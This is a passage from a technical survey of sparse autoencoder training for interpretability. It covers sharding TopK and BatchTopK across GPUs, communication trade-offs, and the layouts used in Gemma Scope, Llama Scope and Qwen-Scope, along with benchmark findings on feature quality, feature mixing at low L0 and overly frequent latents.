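Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by truncating each shard's list to a capacity factor of 2. The term comes from mixture-of-experts models, where it limits how many tokens each expert accepts relative to an even split. Here, each shard sends at most 2k/R scores per token, twice its even share. With k = 64 and eight shards, each shard sends 16 scores per token instead of 64, so every device receives 128 instead of 512.

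The result is wrong if a shard holds more than 16 of a token's true top 64. The program then drops the weakest of them and activates lower-ranked latents from other shards in their place. If the active latents fall into shards at random, the number in one shard follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.6, and has a 0.18% chance of exceeding 16. About 1.4% of tokens would have at least one overfull shard, and the program would miss only about one active latent in 2,900.

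A capacity factor of 1 would be much worse. Each shard would always activate exactly eight latents. This would require no communication, but it would miss 13% of the true top 64.

The factor of 2 is less safe when many shards divide a small k. The table keeps k at 64 and again assumes random placement:

| Shards | Scores allowed per shard | Scores per token, exact | Scores per token, truncated | Chance that a shard is overfull | True top 64 missed |
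|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 512 | 128 | 0.18% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 2 | 4,096 | 128 | 7.9% | 10% |
| 512 | 1 | 32,768 | 512 | 0.7% | 6% |

With 64 shards, each shard holds one active latent on average, and shards with three are fairly common. With 512 shards, the formula gives only a quarter of a score per shard, so the program has to round up to one. This raises the effective capacity factor to 8, but a shard that holds two of the top 64 latents can still send only one score. At least 448 of the 512 shards hold none of the token's active latents, so most of the scores sent are useless.

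Latents aren't distributed across shards quite at random, because training can adapt to the limit on active latents per shard. Two latents that are often active together do better on different shards, just as they do in different buckets of an approximate top-k search. Gao and colleagues don't report how truncation affected accuracy. The effect also depends on their choice of k, because a larger k raises each shard's limit.

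They add that further improvements would require changes to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. One exact alternative is to merge the lists in pairs. Two devices exchange their 64 best scores and keep the best 64 of the 128, then each does the same with a device from another pair, and so on. With 512 shards this takes nine rounds, and each device receives 576 scores per token instead of 32,768. However, each round must wait for the previous one, which adds delay.

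### One cutoff for BatchTopK

BatchTopK needs a single cutoff for all 8,192 tokens and all eight shards. Developers have published little about how their sharded programs find the cutoff, but there are several ways to do it.

For BatchTopK, the program can gather candidates as it does for TopK. One shard could hold all of the 524,288 largest pre-activations in the batch, so an exact method has to send that many scores from each shard, for a total of 8 MiB, the same as for TopK. Truncation, or sending fewer scores, is much safer than for TopK because random differences average out over the batch. A shard should hold about 65,536 of the selected pre-activations, with a standard deviation of only about 240, so it would almost never exceed a capacity factor of 2 by chance. It is more likely to do so because it holds many unusually frequent latents.

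Finding the cutoff by counting, as on a single device, takes even less communication. For each trial cutoff, an all-reduce adds up the counts from the eight devices. A 16-bit format has fewer than 32,768 positive values, so 15 rounds of halving the range are enough. The devices could also each build a histogram with one bin per possible value and add them up in a single exchange of 128 KiB. Many pre-activations may equal the cutoff exactly in 16 bits, so the program also needs a rule for ties.

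A third option is to reuse a cutoff estimated from earlier batches. This avoids communication, but the number of active latents is no longer exactly B × k, so the buffers need spare room. An estimated threshold can also be biased. Zhuo and colleagues trained a version of BatchTopK that shares its budget across layers as well as tokens, then estimated a separate threshold for each latent from 1,000 batches. With these thresholds, the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289 per token, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% during training to 29.0% on held-out data. They attribute this to averaging only over batches in which a latent was active, which sets the thresholds of rare latents too high. A single cutoff for all latents should largely avoid this bias, because every batch provides a value for it.

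If the program also uses data parallelism, each group of devices can find a cutoff for its own tokens, which amounts to BatchTopK with a smaller batch.

### OpenAI's 512-way run

The largest published example of this approach is OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, which Gao and colleagues split into 512 shards of about 32,768 latents each. They combined tensor sharding with data parallelism. At their usual batch size of 131,072 tokens, training on the run's 40 billion tokens would take about 305,000 weight updates.

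GPT-4's activation length isn't public, so we use d = 4,096 as an illustration. The weights and optimizer state would take 4 GiB per shard. If every shard scored all 131,072 tokens, its pre-activations would take another 8 GiB. Across all 512 shards, the pre-activations would take 4 TiB, twice as much as the weights and optimizer state. Sharding the dictionary splits both across the accelerators.

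Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation could be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales. This comparison covers all of their systems work, including the sparse kernels, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from sharding.

The benefit of adding shards is also limited, because it divides the computation but not the all-reduce. Every device still has a partial reconstruction for every token. If 512 devices shared the example's 1,048,576 latents, each would compute for 0.33 milliseconds per step and then spend about as long on the all-reduce. With 16 million latents, the computation would take about 5 milliseconds, so the all-reduce would be a much smaller part of the step. In practice, the all-reduce could take longer, because 512 devices span many machines and the links between machines are often several times slower than those inside them.

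### Why pipelines and fully sharded data parallelism don't fit

Language models often use two other methods, which Gao and colleagues found inapplicable because an SAE has so few layers.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different devices, so one device can run the first layer on new tokens while another runs the second layer on earlier ones. An SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, so it can be split into at most two stages. With 16 million latents and d = 4,096, each stage would still need 1 TiB of memory. The work would also be uneven, because the encoder takes far longer than a sparse decoder.

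Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores a slice of every layer on each device. The devices gather a layer's full weights just before it runs and discard them afterwards. This saves a lot of memory in a network with dozens of layers, because only one or two are complete at any time. In an SAE, however, the encoder contains half of the weights. At 16 million latents, its gathered weights would take 128 GiB in 16 bits, more than an 80 GB device can hold. The example's encoder would fit, at 8 GiB, but the devices would have to move gigabytes of weights and gradients in every step instead of 64 MiB of reconstructions.

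The small number of layers also makes it hard to overlap communication with computation. A deep network can exchange the gradients of its last layers while computing those of earlier ones, but an SAE has little other computation to run during the exchange. Gao and colleagues overlapped computation with the transfer of activations from the host computer and with part of the encoder's data-parallel communication, but this gave only a small improvement.

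### Large batches and parallel overhead

Gao and colleagues call large batches very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training. Exchanging gradients between data-parallel copies, starting each message and running the Adam update take the same time however many tokens a batch contains. Earlier SAE work typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

The table applies the example's estimates to two batch sizes. It assumes sparse kernels and enough memory for every layout, and it leaves out selection.

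| Layout | 8,192 tokens, ms | 131,072 tokens, ms |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 168 | 1,310 |
| Data parallelism, eight devices | 250 | 390 |
| Tensor sharding, eight devices | 21 | 170 |

With the larger batch, data parallelism goes from slower than one device to over three times faster. Tensor sharding is nearly eight times faster than one device at both batch sizes, because its main exchange grows in proportion to the batch. Large batches therefore matter most for the data-parallel part of a mixed layout like OpenAI's. They also help tensor sharding when there are many shards, because each message takes the same time to start however little data it carries.

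Larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same number of tokens. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained to convergence reached about the same error at different batch sizes if the other settings were right. When limited compute ended training before convergence, batch size affected the error substantially. The 16-million-latent SAE was also stopped before convergence, so its large batches saved time but may have made it somewhat less accurate.

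A program can also process several smaller batches and add up their gradients before each update. Zhuo and colleagues do this with four batches of 8,192 tokens. The optimizer then runs a quarter as often, and the memory for the hidden layer doesn't grow.

### Splitting the decoder by dimension

When a dictionary is sharded by latent, the devices sum full reconstructions even when most devices contribute only zeros. Exchanging the active latents instead takes less communication. In the example, their values and indices take about 3 MB per batch, compared with 64 MiB for the reconstructions.

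Zhuo and colleagues build on this idea, following design notes by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They split the encoder by latent, as before, but the decoder by output dimension. With eight devices, each would hold 512 of the 4,096 entries of every decoder direction in the example. The devices first find the active latents and exchange the list. Each device then reconstructs its own 512 entries for every token, using all 64 active latents, so there are no partial sums to add. The devices only need to add their shares of the squared error to get the total loss.

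The backward pass now requires communication between devices. A latent's gradient is the dot product of the error and the latent's decoder direction, and each device can compute only an eighth of it. Summing the parts means exchanging one number per active latent, or 1 MiB per batch in 16 bits. Normalizing the decoder directions also requires communication, because no device holds a whole direction.

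Splitting by dimension divides the decoder's work evenly, whereas splitting by latent gives a device more work when its latents are active often. But splitting by dimension becomes inefficient with very many devices. At 512 devices, each would hold only eight entries of a direction, or 16 bytes, and a GPU would have to read at least 32 bytes to fetch them.

For the example SAE on eight well-connected devices, the new layout would save only about 0.3 of 21 milliseconds. It matters much more for a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to all later layers. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B has only 32,768 latents per layer but about 94 billion weights, 11 times as many as the example SAE. It reconstructs 36 layers at once, or 147,456 numbers per token. The reconstructions for 8,192 tokens take 2.4 GB in 16 bits, even though only 360 latents are active on each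 token.

The team's timings on 128 GPUs separate computation from communication:

| Decoder | Computation, s | Communication, s |
|---|---|---|
| Split by latent, dense | 0.800 | 0.224 |
| Split by dimension, dense | 0.451 | 0.101 |
| Split by dimension, fused sparse kernel | 0.281 | 0.074 |

Splitting by dimension alone more than halved communication. It also cut computation time by 44%, although the number of multiplications stayed the same. Each device accumulates a narrow slice of the output instead of its full width, so it moves less data to and from memory. The team estimates that the decoder's total memory traffic fell by a factor of 2.2.

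TopK suits this layout because each token's list of active latents has a fixed length, whereas JumpReLU's varies, so devices have to pad their messages or change their size. In the team's comparison, a JumpReLU transcoder with a target of 360 active latents per token ended with an average of 452. TopK messages can also be larger early in training if k starts high. Zhuo and colleagues start k at 3,600 and lower it to 360 over the first quarter of training, so their lists are initially ten times as long.

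### Layouts in Gemma Scope and open-source libraries

For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind used as much data parallelism as possible to train the narrowest SAEs, which had about 16,000 latents, and as much tensor sharding as possible for all the wider ones. Most runs used eight TPUv3 chips, though some runs for the widest SAEs used newer TPUv5p chips.

The exception exists because copying activations from the host computer to the accelerators takes time. With tensor sharding, every device needs the whole batch, so the example requires copying 64 MiB to each of eight devices, compared with 8 MiB each under data parallelism. A narrow SAE's update is so quick that the devices would spend much of their time waiting for these copies. *Gemma Scope* therefore recommends using just enough data parallelism to make copying slightly faster than the update. Beyond that point, the devices would spend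 time exchanging full gradients for no benefit. For wide SAEs, giving every device the whole batch also helps because the chip can use each weight for more tokens after loading it from memory.

Researchers who train SAEs for many layers can put whole SAEs on different devices, which is simpler than splitting each dictionary. *Sparsify*, a training library from EleutherAI, copies every SAE to every GPU by default, which its documentation calls simple but very memory-inefficient. For many layers, the documentation recommends assigning each layer's SAE to one GPU. The number of layers must be divisible by the number of GPUs. One documented command uses eight GPUs to train 16 SAEs, one for every second layer of Llama 3 8B. Each GPU trains two SAEs and uses at most 48 GB of memory.

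With this layout, the devices exchange activations but not SAE gradients or partial reconstructions. TopK and BatchTopK work unchanged because each dictionary stays on one GPU. But every SAE has to fit on a single GPU. Two SAEs of 131,072 latents would take 32 GiB in the example's number formats, while one with 1,048,576 would not fit.

Another way to divide a Switch SAE is to place a group of experts on each device. With 64 experts, each of eight devices would hold eight. The program sends each token's activation only to the device with the chosen expert. That device can also compute the reconstruction error, because the activation is the target. The whole batch is 64 MiB, so each device receives about 8 MiB on average, much less than in the all-reduce of partial reconstructions. A popular expert can keep the other devices waiting, so load balancing is also useful for reducing idle time.

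The research group OpenMOSS publishes a training library that supports data parallelism and tensor sharding. The 2025 version of its *Language Model SAEs* describes using the former to generate activations and the latter to train the SAE. Its example script for Llama-3.1 8B trains dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents on a single GPU each, but shards a dictionary of 524,288 latents across two. By the example's formula, the largest dictionary would need 64 GiB, and the language model's 16-bit weights would take another 15 GiB, which together slightly exceed the memory of one 80 GB device.

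The same version came with a warning that some of its parallel strategies were not working. OpenMOSS has since renamed the library *Llamascopium*, and now advertises support for any combination of data, model and attention-head parallelism, with a choice of ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK. According to OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines*, the library relies on PyTorch's device mesh, which arranges devices in a grid, typically with one axis for each kind of parallelism. The mesh identifies which GPUs hold the parts of an array, and therefore which ones have to communicate when a computation needs the whole array (ezyang, 2025). For example, 16 GPUs could form a two-by-eight grid, with each row holding a copy of the dictionary split over its eight devices. The GPUs would then exchange partial reconstructions along the rows and weight gradients along the columns.

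## What the efficient designs do to feature quality

The papers that introduced TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU compared designs mainly by reconstruction accuracy at equal L0. But finding concepts in a language model requires latents that match them, and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that.

In June 2024, Anthropic published an early outside comparison by Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly, who tested TopK and Gated SAEs against standard ones. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Cunningham and Conerly found TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable. However, TopK had more latents that were active very often, which tended to be harder to interpret when L0 was high. The comparison predates BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

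*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, compared TopK directly with the L1 design. With other settings equal, TopK achieved the same or better reconstruction with about 50 active latents per token instead of 150. GPT-4o rated 768 latents from three layers on how consistent their meaning was, and the two designs scored about the same. However, GPT-4o was given only the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly. TopK mainly removes weak activations, so this test would miss most of TopK's effect on interpretability.

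### Eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They scored each SAE on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well from the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
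| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labeled concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact |
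| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |

The seven designs were ReLU with an L1 penalty, P-annealing (a variant with a different sparsity penalty), Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and is trained to minimize the summed reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on up to the full width. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general concepts. The version tested used BatchTopK as its activation function.

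Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs reconstructed about equally well, though P-annealing and ReLU were still behind. The order was different on the other measures. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures despite its mediocre reconstruction.

ReLU did worst on loss recovered, absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. This is the best evidence that the newer designs' easier training did not come with worse features. ReLU's one clear success was in detecting a concept with a single latent, where it was the best design at 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

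Matryoshka's advantage comes from its loss, so a Matryoshka SAE can still use BatchTopK and sparse kernels. A sparse decoder that adds the active latents in dictionary order computes every nested reconstruction along the way, much as in HierarchicalTopK. The forward pass then needs only one extra error calculation per nested dictionary.

Using the saved compute to train a larger dictionary gives mixed results. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations. SAEs of every width were trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones may have been further from convergence.

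Small differences in these scores mean little. The designs scored almost the same on sparse probing, and Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen's team suspects that such a small language model represents the tested concepts too weakly for the advantage to show.

### Synthetic data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid much of this noise in SynthSAEBench by generating activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. On average, 34 features are active at once. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs on real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

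The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the true feature closest to it. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. Matryoshka again scored best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed nearly identically at L0 values of 20 and 25, so choosing the one that is easier to train sacrifices little feature quality here. The L1 design did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper trees, but it was best at recovering feature directions when the strength of each feature varied a lot.

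Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained much more information than any SAE extracted. All the features here are linear directions, so nonlinear features, the usual explanation, can't account for the gap.

Using more compute in the encoder can improve reconstruction without producing better features. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and compares the remainder with the whole dictionary again. In the worked example with 2^20 latents and k = 64, a direct implementation would need 64 full-sized matrix products per batch, which would take 4.5 seconds instead of 70 milliseconds. In SynthSAEBench, this design had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, it explained more variance but matched the true features less well.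 It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error.

### How a low L0 mixes features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, the same two authors argue that an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong features because those features reconstruct its input better. Their proof starts with two features and one active latent per token. For example, the features could be "dog" and "corgi", with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when present. "Dog" occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with "corgi" on another 40%.

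A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. In the alternative dictionary here, the dog latent points along 0.6 × dog + 0.4 × corgi, rescaled to length 1.

| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Dog and corgi | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

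The correct dictionary can't represent both features at once, so it loses one of them on every corgi token. The mixed latent is slightly wrong everywhere but has less than half the average error. If the other latent can change too, the error falls to zero, with one latent pointing along "dog" and the other along dog + corgi. The dog latent is then inactive on corgis (feature absorption), and no latent represents "corgi" alone.

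The same pressure exists with any number of features if some tokens have more active features than k allows. Take a correct latent i that is active on tokens where feature j is present but j's own latent missed the cut. Tilting latent i's direction toward j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on those tokens by about

2ε · mᵢ · mⱼ

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On all other tokens, the error rises only in proportion to ε². For a small enough tilt the gain is larger, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

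The proof leaves out biases, and without them features mix if they sometimes occur together. In experiments with ordinary SAEs, the mixing depended on the correlation between features and disappeared when the correlation was zero. Latents picked up a positive component of features that tended to occur with their own and a negative component of features that tended not to. Negative components may be the bigger problem in practice, because most concepts rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

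In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore rank the SAE above the correct dictionary, and most of the published case for the newer designs consists of such comparisons. The L0 of 5 was too low, and every latent in that SAE mixed features. With an L0 of 18, which was too high, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many of them correctly.

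### Finding a suitable L0

Mixing leaves a trace in the decoder. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. *Sparse but Wrong* measures this with the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = (2 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i<j} |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. In the test with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. To apply the method to a language model, a researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0, plots c_dec and picks the point just before it rises sharply on the low side. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this point was at an L0 of around 200, which was also where sparse probing worked best.

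The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding an exact value. On one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones.

Computing c_dec takes only seconds even for the example dictionary, but each point on the curve requires a separate training run. With sparse kernels, a run of 10 billion tokens at 168 milliseconds per step takes about 2.4 days, so trying five values of k would take 12 days, although TopK was supposed to make such sweeps unnecessary. Tuning on a narrower dictionary would save compute but probably give too low a k. In the toy model with 50 features, the best L0 for an SAE with 25 latents was about 7.6.

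A higher L0 also reduces the benefit of sparse kernels. In the example, raising L0 from 64 to 200 active latents adds only about 12 milliseconds per step. But with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 200 is close to the break-even point on an H100, so sparse decoding would save almost nothing.

### A wrong L0 is easy to impose

A researcher who trains with TopK or BatchTopK gets exactly the L0 they choose, whether or not it suits the data. Most SAEs with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring released SAEs, have fewer than 100 active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* puts the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at 200 to 250. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2026, uses k = 20 for SAEs on the same layer. Those SAEs have only 16,384 latents, so their best L0 may be somewhat lower than 200 to 250, but probably not ten times lower.

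Karvonen and colleagues recommend a lower L0 than 200, between 50 and 150, as a compromise between their measures. Lower values often made latents easier to interpret, while scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better above 400. Both studies suggest that an L0 of 20 is too low for most uses, but they don't establish how much higher it should be.

L1 designs probably mix features too. *Sparse but Wrong* tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but an L1 penalty would also encourage mixing in the dog and corgi example. With separate latents, a token with both features activates two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along dog + corgi reconstructs the same token at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty on tokens with only "dog" is the same either way, so the combined latent gives a lower L1 loss even though nothing limits the number of active latents.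 It also gives a lower L0 penalty in JumpReLU, which counts one latent instead of two. TopK with k = 2 gives both dictionaries the same loss in this example, because both reconstruct every token perfectly.

An L1 penalty therefore makes it harder to choose an L0, and it doesn't protect against a bad choice. This is consistent with the SAEBench results, where the L1 design did worse than all the others on absorption.

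### Latents that are active too often

In the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, but these latents were few and nearly disappeared in the sparsest SAEs. With a cutoff of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU, and considerably more at higher L0. At both cutoffs, JumpReLU had at most as many frequent latents as TopK.

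The loss may explain part of the difference. A Gated SAE's L1 penalty grows in proportion to how strongly a latent activates, so a latent that activates both strongly and often adds a lot to the loss. JumpReLU and TopK don't penalize activation strength.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to JumpReLU's loss could remove these latents, but saw no obvious way to do the same for TopK. They also warned that removing the latents might eliminate JumpReLU's accuracy advantage over Gated SAEs. Google DeepMind later penalized frequent activation when it trained Gemma Scope 2.

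*Llama Scope* set a target for its TopK SAEs that fewer than 2% of latents should be active on more than 10% of tokens. This target is too loose to matter, because with an average of 50 active latents per token, at most 500 latents can be active on 10% of tokens, which is 1.5% of even the narrower dictionaries.

Raising L0 to avoid mixing could make frequent latents more common. All the SAEs in the DeepMind comparison had an L0 below 100, so the comparison doesn't show how many frequent latents there would be at an L0 of 200.

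### What the large releases chose

Four large open suites use TopK, JumpReLU or both:

| Suite | Dictionary widths | Activation function | L0 | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | Several per location | Slightly better accuracy at equal L0; a variable number of active latents per token |
| Llama Scope (2024) | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | 50 | L0 known in advance; latents independent of each other after conversion |
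| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Up to 1 million | JumpReLU | Steered by a quadratic penalty | Control of L0 and fewer very frequent latents |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK | 50 or 100 | Wider dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer detail |

Google DeepMind could accept JumpReLU's sweep over λ in *Gemma Scope* because it released the results. The main suite has over 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, so a user who prefers a higher L0 may find a suitable dictionary in the release. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, partly so that it could retrain SAEs at will. It estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once.

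*Llama Scope* has 256 SAEs with one sparsity level each, so setting k directly avoided hundreds of sweeps. The team lowered the number of active latents from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training and needed no auxiliary loss against dead latents. Converting the SAEs to JumpReLU stops strong latents from switching off weaker ones, but the number of active latents (L0) can then drift. On texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose from 50 to 55 and the error rose by 12%.

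*Qwen-Scope* includes 544 dictionaries, covering every layer of seven models at two settings each. It doesn't explain why the team chose TopK, but a sweep for each dictionary would have multiplied the already large amount of compute needed for training. The team used AuxK, and almost all of the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents. By the standard of *Sparse but Wrong*, the L0 values of 50 and 100 in *Qwen-Scope* and 50 in *Llama Scope* may be too low, although nobody has established the right value for these models.

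According to He and colleagues at Alibaba, Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope releases include transcoders and SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream.

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide for choosing between the suites. *Llama Scope* divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of its squared distance from the mean, which makes explained variance look higher whenever the mean is far from zero. Qwen's team removed activations with extremely large norms during training but, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), did not specify the threshold, so an outside evaluation can't reproduce the filter exactly.
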